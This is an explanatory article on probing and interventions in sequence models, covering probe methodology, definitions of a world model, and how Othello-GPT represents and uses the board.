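# Do Probes Show That Sequence Models Have World Models?

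## What is a world model, and what can a probe show about one?

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text, the next move of a game or the next turn on a route. The language models behind chatbots are sequence models. Researchers also train many much smaller ones on board games, because a board game has exact rules and a position that anyone can check. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on lists of moves from the game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white from the numbers that the network computes internally. The probes made few errors.

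Some researchers take results of this kind as evidence that the network has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state of whatever produced its data. The state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. In Othello, it is the arrangement of the discs and whose turn it is. Sceptics answer that good predictions can come from surface statistics, meaning many correlations that involve no model of the game. They add that a classifier trained by people who already know the board may find a representation of it that the network never uses. The dispute is still open. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) calls it central to research on language, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, concludes that the findings fit neither a "stochastic parrot" nor a mind that understands.

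Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Two people can accept every number in the Othello experiment and still disagree about whether the network has a world model, because one is asking whether the board can be recovered from the network and the other is asking whether the network plays as though there were a single board.

### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

The items in a sequence model's vocabulary are called tokens. For Othello there are 60, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). At every point in a sequence, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training starts with random weights. An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that token's probability. It repeats this over millions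 of sequences. The training procedure includes no description of the board and no explicit reward for representing one.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output. Most of the models in this debate are transformers, and in a transformer the activations have a convenient layout. Each position in the sequence has its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its place in the sequence. Every layer then adds to it twice. Writing h for the vector at position i:

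h(i) ← h(i) + attention(h(1), …, h(i))

h(i) ← h(i) + MLP(h(i))

The attention step uses the vectors at the current and all earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network) uses only the vector at the current position, so attention is the only step that moves information along the sequence. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that the components of all layers share.

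Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so information written at an early layer can survive to a late one. Researchers can therefore look for a fixed direction in the stream (a fixed weighting of its entries) that carries the same meaning at every layer. Editing one vector at one layer may have little effect, because later layers still draw information from the unedited vectors at earlier positions.

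### How a probe works

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a chosen property from another network's activations. To build one for an Othello square, a researcher runs many games through the network, saves the activation vector x at some layer after each move, and uses an ordinary program to work out what was on that square. The researcher trains the probe on most of these pairs of vector and square state, then tests it on the rest. The network's weights don't change.

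The usual linear probe has a separate classifier for each square. Each classifier computes three weighted sums of the entries of x, one each for empty, black and white, and converts them into probabilities, p = softmax(Wx). A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. This lets the probe combine entries in ways that no weighted sum can. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it on examples the probe wasn't trained on.

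For quantities such as latitude or a year of death, the probe is a regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people and events through language models and kept the residual-stream vector at the last token of each name. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix A, and put the true coordinates or dates in Y. Ridge regression looks for the weights W that minimize

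‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the solution has a closed form:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The left-hand term of the sum is the squared error. The other is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets how heavy it is. The penalty is needed because A has thousands of columns, enough for an unpenalized fit to chase accidents of the training names. The standard score is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for:

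R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the mean. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the mean every time. On new data, a bad probe can score below 0. A probe with a high R² can still make large errors in everyday units. When R² is 0.9, the typical error is √0.1, or about a third, of the quantity's standard deviation, which is a large distance for latitudes across the whole world.

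### How a probe can succeed when the network has learned nothing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a network's activations, as long as the activations preserve the input without loss. Given the activations of an Othello network, a large enough probe could learn to replay the game and compute the board itself.

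Researchers disagree about how expressive a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want the simplest possible probe, so that they can attribute its success to the network, and others want the most expressive one available, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the network.

Using a linear probe makes it less likely that the probe itself supplies the structure it finds, but doesn't rule this out. The vectors in Gurnee and Tegmark's larger models have between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, so a linear probe has that many weights to fit for each coordinate, and they acknowledge that this leaves room for substantial memorization. They also describe a subtler failure, in which a model's only geographic information is a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A linear probe could weight the France feature by France's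 latitude and longitude, and do the same for every other country, which would place each city at the middle of its country. The resulting map would look plausible, but all of its geometry would have come from the probe's training labels.

A probe may also succeed because the property was already in the input. The standard check is an untrained baseline, which applies the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights. Random layers scramble their input but preserve most of its information, so a probe can usually recover something. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) made this comparison with an untrained LSTM, a recurrent design that predates the transformer. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a network trained to construct drug molecules and decoded chemical properties from its activations for 32,054 molecules.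 The score for drug-likeness was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with random weights. For molecular size and weight, the random network did slightly better. The paper therefore does not treat the probe scores as evidence that the network acquired chemical knowledge in training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, turns the comparison into a statistical test. The test fits a probe to each of B randomized copies of the network and counts the number, k, that score at least as well as the probe on the real network. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). Probes for the sentiment of film reviews in the language model BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin on every layer, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomized copies.

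A tie with the baseline means that training did not make the information easier to decode, though the trained network may still contain it. The result also depends on which weights are randomized. Scrambling every weight tests the whole network, while keeping the learned token vectors and scrambling only the layers above them tests what those layers add. This choice is important for place names because static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, computed from the words it occurs with) already contain some geographic information.

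### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's own remedy is to change the labels without changing the network. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language network that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence. Grammar can't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognize the word from its vector and remember its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as the check on whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful.

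| Vectors from | Probe | Tagging accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 31.4 |
| untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | linear | 96.3 | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the linear and nonlinear probes tag almost equally well, but the nonlinear probe also gets 92.8% of the random tags right, against 71.2% for the linear one, so its tagging accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The probe on layer 2 is barely more accurate than the one on the untrained network, but its selectivity is nearly eleven points higher. Both checks are needed because someone who compared only accuracy might conclude that the layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relies on word identity, while the probe on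 layer 2 has less information about word identity to use and must rely on something the layer computes.

But selectivity relies on the questionable assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. It would have ranked worst on selectivity among the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. If a network keeps word identity easy to recover, random labels also become easier to learn, so part of the control score is due to the network.

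The control for coordinates is simpler. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the targets among the places ten times, retrained the probe each time, and reported how much lower the real probe's error was, as a proportion of the control error. When the test names are new to the probe, this is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's, because memorizing a random coordinate for Rome does not help the probe predict Oslo's. It mostly measures the error expected by chance. The same is largely true of the shuffled labels in *Refit the Probe* (2026), which probed networks that track simple states, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Control probes stayed within 0.002 of the 0.5 expected by chance, and real probes reached at least 0.9997. Chance and label frequencies cannot explain this gap, but an untrained baseline is needed to test whether training produced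 it.

### Decodable, used, coherent

Even a probe that passes every control supports only one claim, that the state is decodable. Two further claims need evidence of their own.

To test whether the network uses the state that a probe finds, researchers intervene by editing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In a network that predicts Othello moves, they can edit the activations until the probe's reading for one square changes from a white disc to a black one. If the network's predictions shift to the moves that are legal on the altered board, the encoded board was affecting its predictions. If the predictions don't change, the probe had found something that the network doesn't use.

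The other is that the model's behaviour is coherent with a single world. A coherent model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they don't. If two sequences of Othello moves end in the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A network might encode the board in one half of its activations but compute its predictions entirely from the other half, so that a probe could decode the board even though the network doesn't use it. A network might also use its board in most positions but stop representing it accurately in long or unusual games, so that its behaviour fits no single board. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a network trained on routes through Manhattan and concluded that neither successful behaviour nor a faithful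 representation is enough on its own to settle whether and how a transformer models its world.

Interventions have a problem similar to the one with powerful probes. One common method fits a map between a network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. It then copies the part of the activations assigned to one variable from the run on one input into the run on another, and measures how often the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also obtained 100% agreement from language models with random weights, on a task that requires identifying which of two named people is the recipient in a sentence. This problem does not arise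 with linear maps. It is also less of a concern when the probe was trained only to decode the state and not to make the edits succeed, as in the Othello experiment.

### The criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) bases its definition of a world model on probing. The definition starts with a world W, which can be anything that produces data, such as an Othello game in progress. An observation function α maps the world to the network's input X, which in this example is the written list of moves. The network computes an output Y from X. The definition splits this computation at some layer into f₁, which maps the input to the activations Z, and f₂, which maps the activations to the output.

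The world model M is a simplified version of the world. For Othello it could be the contents of the 64 squares, leaving out the players, the table and the clock. There are two routes to M. A modelling function φ₁ goes there directly from the world, as a spectator does who copies down the board. The probe g goes there from the activations. The network contains the world model M if the two routes agree:

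φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Reading from the right, we write down the moves, run the network on them up to the chosen layer, apply the probe, and get the board that the spectator copied.

Without restrictions on g and φ₁, the equation is too easy to satisfy, because we can pick any function g, call its output M, and define φ₁ to match. Both functions must therefore come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For g this usually means linear functions, though single neurons or very small networks would also do. Choosing a class for φ₁ is harder because most worlds have no mathematical description, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg fall back on functions that a person can interpret, such as a reader's judgement of whether a review is favourable. They admit that this class is vague.

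Three more conditions either rule out trivial cases or tie the world model to what the network does. One is that the world model must be "learned", meaning that no function as simple as the probe computes it directly from the input. In Othello, for example, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, since it depends only on whether that square's token has appeared. A linear probe that recovers occupied squares therefore shows nothing about the network. Disc colour can meet the condition because later moves flip discs, so in general no linear function of the moves gives it.

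A network's inputs can contain a lot of information about the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a theorem of Floris Takens about dynamical systems, which are systems whose present state determines the next. Suppose that n numbers describe the full state but an observer records only one number at each step. One reading is generally not enough to determine the state, but under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive readings corresponds one-to-one, and smoothly, to the full state. The state of a swinging pendulum is its angle and its speed, so n is 2, and five successive angles are enough to determine both. If a network is trained to predict the next reading and its activations mirror the whole hidden system, it may therefore be doing no more than keeping the last few inputs side by side.

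Comparing simple functions of the input with simple functions of the activations is hard when the input and activations differ greatly in size, since a linear map from a longer vector has more weights to fit. For such cases, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg borrow a test from Hewitt and Liang, which is to replace f₁ with a random function and see whether a probe can still recover M. This test is nearly the same as the untrained baseline.

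A world model is "emergent" if no function as simple as the probe can compute it from the network's output. The term does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training. A network trained to report the sentiment of a text will represent sentiment internally, so finding it there is unsurprising. An Othello network, by contrast, is trained to name the next move, which does not specify the colour of every disc.

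The last condition is "causal". In its strong form, which the definition calls causally complete, M fixes the network's entire output: there is a function φ₂ with φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. That may be attainable for a network that does modular addition, and hardly for a chatbot. The weaker form concerns one aspect A of the output, extracted by a function h, and requires that

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

For Othello, A could be the set of moves that the network treats as legal. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the writer's mood. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. The neuron controls the tone but does not determine the next letter. To establish causality, researchers should test the equation on ordinary activations and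 also on artificial ones that no real input produces, which an intervention supplies.

The definition is lenient in three ways. M only has to represent the current state, so the network need not be able to simulate the results of an action, though many reinforcement learning researchers would expect that of a world model. The definition also allows the equations to hold only approximately, in which case the world model explains only part of the behaviour and rough shortcuts may explain the rest. They can also hold for only some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that such a local world model is the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

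The definition is strict in requiring us to look inside the system. A tic-tac-toe program could predict the next board perfectly by storing every possible sequence of moves in a table, with the resulting board beside each. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg find it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, because arguments about world models are about how a system works, and often about whether it will also succeed in new cases. In the table, two orders of play that reach the same position are separate rows, and nothing in the program connects them.

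Others define a world model by behaviour alone. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, for example, compare the continuations a model allows after different histories. By that standard, the tic-tac-toe table has a world model, and a network may lack one even if a probe can decode the board perfectly.

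## How was a board found inside a model trained only on Othello moves?

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc along a row, column or diagonal between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player who can't do this passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

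Because a move can flip discs already on the board, a list of moves shows which squares hold a disc but not the discs' current colours. A disc that black places on move 5 can turn white on move 12 and black again on move 21, each time because of a move on another square. Finding the current colours requires replaying the game or doing something equivalent.

### Othello-GPT and its training games

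Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. The input doesn't include which player made each move, and the tokens for the squares start as unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn from the games even that C4 is next to B4.

One version of the model, the championship version, learned from four-fifths of a collection of 140,526 games between human players. The other, the synthetic version, learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. To predict a move in a championship game, a network has to guess what a strong player would choose. The random games contain no strategy, so the best a network can do is work out which moves are legal and spread its probability over them.

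On games held out from training, the synthetic version's top-ranked next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. These rates count only the top-ranked move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) added up the probability that the synthetic version gives to all illegal moves and found that this total grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% by move 58. The model is therefore less accurate near the end of a game than the 0.01% rate suggests.

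Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorize them all, but Li and colleagues tested for memorization anyway. They left out every game that starts with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained a new model on 20 million of the others. Its error rate on the excluded games was 0.02%. Memory of whole games can't explain that, although, as they point out, some positions from those games can also arise from other openings.

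### What the probes could read

The researchers trained a separate set of probes for each layer. The table gives the error rates for each network at its best layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 52.95% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe, error (%) | Nonlinear probe, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| championship | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| synthetic | 20.4 | 1.7 |

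Training the network made nonlinear probes much more accurate but made little difference to linear ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a form that can't be recovered by a weighted sum of its activations.

The untrained row is also evidence that the nonlinear probe wasn't working out the board from the moves itself. The untrained network's activations still carry much of the move list, but the probe's hidden layer lowered the error there by barely a point. So most of the computation must have happened inside the trained network. This evidence isn't conclusive, because random weights may scramble the moves too badly for a small probe to recover them.

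In the synthetic version, the nonlinear probe's error falls from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rises to 4.6% after the eighth, where the network has to produce a move. This pattern is consistent with the network working out the board over several layers.

### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, Li and colleagues changed it. Their procedure has six steps:

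1. Run the network on an unfinished game as far as layer 4, and take the activation vector x at the latest move. The probe reads a board B from it.
2. Pick one square and write down a board B′ that differs from B only there, for example with a black disc in place of a white one.
3. Hold the probe's weights fixed and adjust the vector instead, by gradient descent, until the probe reads B′. With L for the probe's error measured against B′ and α for the step size, each adjustment is x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x.
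4. Put the edited vector back and compute the next layer. This layer may undo the edit, because the vectors at earlier moves still carry the old board. In one example, a disc on C4 was back to its original colour one layer later.
5. Edit again, and repeat after every layer up to the last.
6. Take the network's N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′. Count the illegal moves among them, and add the legal moves that are missing.

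They tested the edit on 1,000 positions where the edited board could occur in a real game. When scored against B′, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

Another 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have included such a board, so the network can't have memorized which moves usually follow it. It had to derive the moves from the altered discs, either by applying the rules or through many local shortcuts. The edit used only the probe, which had no information about which moves were legal, so the network's later layers computed the legal moves from the discs.

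Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on synthetic games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if strategy influences the prediction.

### A code relative to the player

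The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the synthetic version to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Black discs are therefore "mine" when black is to play and "yours" one move later. These probes were almost always right.

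Storing discs relative to the player to move suits the task because the rules are the same for both players. A network that does this can find legal moves in the same way for both colours, whereas one that stored discs as black or white would need either two methods or an extra conversion.

To see why a linear probe for black and white can't read such a code, suppose the network stores two numbers. One is c, which is +1 if the disc on a certain square is mine and −1 if it is yours. The other is q, which is +1 when black is to play and −1 when white is. A linear probe computes a score wc + vq + b, and it should come out positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Leaving passes aside, black is to play on odd-numbered moves, so there are four cases:

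| Disc | Next move | Label | c | q | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | odd | mine | +1 | +1 | w + v + b |
| black | even | yours | −1 | −1 | −w − v + b |
| white | odd | yours | −1 | +1 | −w + v + b |
| white | even | mine | +1 | −1 | w − v + b |

The scores for the two black discs add up to 2b, and so do the scores for the two white discs. For a linear probe to get every row right, 2b would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product cq, which is +1 for black and −1 for white in every row. That would explain why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

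This also explains the size of the linear probes' errors. About 47% of squares are empty in an average position. A probe that recognized every empty square and tossed a coin for the colour of the rest would be right 47 + 53/2, or about 73.5%, of the time. The linear probe for black and white in Nanda and colleagues' experiments levelled off at 75%, hardly better. Their accuracies at three depths were:

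| Probe | First layer probed (%) | Fourth (%) | Seventh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, untrained network | 37 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

They added a baseline that ignores the network and gives the most common state of each square at each point in the game, which scored 61.8%. The untrained row is harder to trust because its accuracies are below the 47% from always answering "empty", and a well-fitted probe should never do worse than a constant answer. Li and colleagues' linear probes were right more than 70% of the time on an untrained network, so theirs is the fairer comparison.

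Once the code is linear, the edit becomes simple. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ ← x + αp

where p is the direction and α sets the strength. On 1,000 test cases this cut the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10, against 0.12 for gradient descent. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which brought the errors from 2.73 down to 0.02. Erasing is a demanding test because it contradicts the input. The erased square's token is still in the move list, and in real play an occupied square never becomes empty again.

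### Later replications

Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a fresh copy of the network and found both ingredients in the four-row example. A linear probe identified whose turn it was more than 99% of the time. Counting moves isn't quite enough to do this, because a pass gives one player two turns in a row. The network also responded as one with a relative code should when Baldwin changed the turn from white to black in an early layer. The middle layers built a board with most of the colours exchanged, and the network then predicted black's legal moves along with a couple of wrong ones.

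Baldwin then replaced whole boards, using the inverse of the probe to compute a complete activation vector for a position from a different game and overwriting the network's own vector with it. This worked best after layer 4 or 5, where the network's output largely matched the substituted board. The overwriting erases everything else the network had computed at that position, so the board alone must have carried most of what the later layers needed. But edits to single squares sometimes changed other squares too. In one case, flipping the disc on A1 also flipped B2, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlapped. The network's predictions then matched the board that the probe now read instead of the intended one.

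In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg edited several squares at once and reported almost no errors. They tried many edit strengths on each test position, which probably makes the result look better than it is. They also found that the 192 separate directions (three for each of 64 squares) can be rebuilt from one set of vectors for squares and another for colours, so the directions share a structure that individual probes don't show.

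The finding also holds for some variants of Othello. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on games with different rules, including one that removes trapped discs from the board. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" could decode those boards, and edits changed the predicted moves accordingly.

### How much of the accuracy comes from flips?

Much of an accuracy of 75%, or even 99%, may come from information about where discs have been placed. To measure how much, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gave ordinary classifiers a summary of the moves that recorded whether someone had played on each square, which player, and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. From that summary alone, the classifiers correctly labeled 80% of squares as black, white or empty, and 81% as mine, theirs or empty.

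The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5% in the same tests, lower than the no-flip board, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for mine and theirs scored 98.6%. Garg divides this probe's lead over the no-flip board by the largest possible lead, which is the gap between the no-flip score and the 100% that a perfect replay of the moves would score. By this measure, the probe recovers 92% of the accuracy that accounting for flips adds.

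The test also helps address a weakness of the untrained baseline, whose random weights scramble the moves. Here the classifiers get the moves in a readable form and still perform far worse than the probe. Garg acknowledges that a better summary, one that included guesses about likely flips, would close some of the gap.

### A board that the network doesn't use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the relative code independently and then looked for it in smaller networks. Even a network with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read about 91% of board squares correctly from this network, about the same as from the first layer of the full-sized network.

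Hazineh and colleagues tested whether the networks use the encoded board to predict moves. They took a position with two possible next moves and ran the network on the game with one of them added. They then edited the activations to encode the board that the other move would have produced, and checked whether the predictions came to resemble those for that move. This worked in the eight-layer network, mostly for edits in the middle layers and early in the game, but not in the one-layer network. A network with four layers and a single head behaved like the eight-layer one.

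The result for the one-layer network follows partly from its design. After the only layer, the network just turns the vector into a score for each move, so no computation is left that could work out legal moves from an edited board. This may also explain why edits to the last two layers of the large network had no effect, even though probes are most accurate there. Still, the small network does not use the board to compute its moves.

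Here a probe can read a board that the network doesn't use, so the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model has to rest on the interventions. If the no-flip score of 81% from Garg's test carries over to these networks, the one-layer network's 91% recovers only about half of the accuracy that flips add.

### Seven other models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, distrusted probes because a probe can pick up spurious correlations and separate probes for separate squares don't reveal how the whole board is arranged. They trained seven language models on Othello games: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the synthetic games, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text didn't consistently help and often hurt performance. On the championship games, 13.6% of GPT-2's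 moves were illegal with this earlier training, compared with 5.6% without it.

Their main evidence is a comparison they call unsupervised grounding. Grounding usually means connecting symbols to the things they stand for, and they describe the result as a model identifying the right positions on a board without any labels, with up to 99% accuracy. The method comes from machine translation, where it matches the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. Here it fits a linear map W that makes the final-layer vectors of one Othello model resemble those of another. Training adjusts W until a second network, trained to distinguish the mapped vectors from the other model's vectors, can no longer do so. After some refinement, the score is the average cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and their counterparts, which measures how nearly they point the same way. The published unsupervised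 scores range from 72.6% to 97.2%.

The score is calculated without reference to the board. It measures whether two models arrange their activations alike, which they can do for reasons unrelated to the discs. For example, both receive the same moves, so both could encode the latest move and the length of the game. The seven models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage they chose an illegal move in 24% to 38% of positions on the synthetic data. If models with such high error rates can reach similarities of 80% or 90%, a high similarity is not evidence that they represent the board.

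The scores also need a baseline, but the table that reports them has no row for untrained models. When Chawla and colleagues rotated one set of probe directions to fit another as closely as possible, even randomized directions reached a similarity of about 0.68. Their setting was different, so the number doesn't apply directly here, but a fitted map can create similarity here too.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the vectors for different squares. In their examples, the square with the vector most similar to that of the model's chosen square was next to it on the board. This suggests that the models learn how the squares are laid out, but it isn't evidence about whether they track the discs. Yuan and Søgaard consider their evidence considerably stronger than the earlier experiments, but it is weaker on the disputed point because none of it tests whether a model represents a particular position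 or uses that representation. Their work adds breadth by showing that seven quite different models can learn to play legally from moves alone.

### Learned, emergent and causal

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires a world model to be learned, emergent and causal. For the synthetic version of Othello-GPT, there is strong evidence that the board is learned and not just readable from the input. A linear classifier gets 80% of squares right from Garg's no-flip summary, which is easier to use than the raw moves, while a linear probe on the activations gets 98.6%.

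The case for calling the board "emergent" rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The legal moves don't determine every disc's colour, since some discs, like the one on A1 in Baldwin's example, don't affect which moves are legal.

The weaker form of "causal" holds to a close approximation for the set of legal moves. The edits worked on ordinary and impossible boards, with two editing methods, and in separately trained networks. The stronger form, in which the board fixes the entire output, is more doubtful. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the whole board becomes readable with the layer at which the legal moves are all correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board was readable, and this happened more often as the game went on. Editing the board late in the game still cut the errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network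 was still using it. On crowded boards, the network may also have had a quicker way to find the moves.

Most of this evidence concerns the synthetic version. In the championship version, the best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of squares. Keyon Vafa and colleagues later found that this model can treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that leads to the same board. Even if a network uses the board to predict the next move, it may not use the board for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that Othello models with nearly perfect legal play did not use the board when they were trained further on new tasks.

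## Does the Othello model apply the rules or many local shortcuts?

The edits to Othello-GPT's activations show that the network computes a board and uses it to predict legal moves. They don't show how it gets from the list of moves to the board, or from the board to the legal moves. An ordinary program would replay the game, using one procedure to find trapped discs anywhere on the board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined the synthetic version of the network and concluded that it probably has no such procedure. Their best guess was that it combines many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares. Any one rule can be wrong, but together they almost always give the right board. Lin and colleagues called this an interim report and could not rule out that a single compact algorithm works alongside the rules.

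### One rule in full

The rule they documented best concerns A4, a square on the edge of the board, and the three squares that run inwards from it:

*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

"Theirs" here means the colour of the player who has just moved, because the network codes discs relative to the player who moves next. The rule is a sensible guess, because a disc played on A4 must trap at least one disc, and any discs on B4 and C4 are likely candidates. But the trapped discs may instead lie along the edge or a diagonal, and then B4 or C4 can keep the next player's colour.

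*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note that accompanies the post, traces the rule through the network. Each layer's MLP has 2,048 neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and, if the sum is high enough, adds a fixed vector to the stream. Neuron 421 in the second layer adds a vector that moves the probe's reading of B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine". The A4 token raises this neuron's sum. A neuron in the first layer lowers the sum unless B4 appears earlier in the move list, and three attention heads supply that information. The note doesn't trace how the network checks C4.

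The note then follows neuron 421 through 50 games. In 13 of them, at least one of B4 and C4 did not end up as "theirs" after A4. In six of the 13, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, one or both discs had the other colour, but the neuron fired anyway. Both squares were therefore "theirs" in 37 of the 44 games in which it fired (84%). In the seven games where they were not, later layers corrected the colours by the fifth layer at the latest.

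These temporary mistakes are good evidence for shortcuts. If the model computed which discs each move traps, it would not mark C4 wrongly in an early layer and correct it two layers later.

Even for the squares it covers, though, the rule accounts for only part of the network's reading. At one early move, the network's reading of C4 went from undecided after the first layer to "theirs" after the second. Neuron 421 supplied about 37% of that change, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from A4 having just been played, so the rule accounts for 0.37 × 0.60, or about 22%, of the change. Two other neurons in the layer supplied a further 30%, and both also push several squares in that line towards "theirs". Lin and colleagues infer that the network builds the whole board by adding up rules like this one. That is plausible, but they traced only one such rule in full.

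### From the board to the legal moves

The evidence about the other step is much broader. A move is legal if an unbroken, straight run of the opponent's discs starts next to the empty square and is followed by one of the player's own. Three lines lead away from a corner, and the run on each can be one to six discs long, so 18 arrangements make a move there legal. All 64 squares together have 1,036 such arrangements, but 76 of these belong to the four central squares, where nobody plays.

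Lin and colleagues treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector and checked, across 60,000 positions, whether it fired exactly when one of the arrangements for a square was present. They scored the match with F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. They found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99. In the fifth to seventh layers, neurons that each served a single move covered 75.2% of the arrangements at this standard and 90.6% at a looser one.

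Disabling one of these detectors in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so several neurons probably contribute to predicting each move. In the last layer, disabling a detector raised that probability by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that these last-layer neurons lower the probabilities of moves so that all legal moves are about equally likely, as they are in the random training games.

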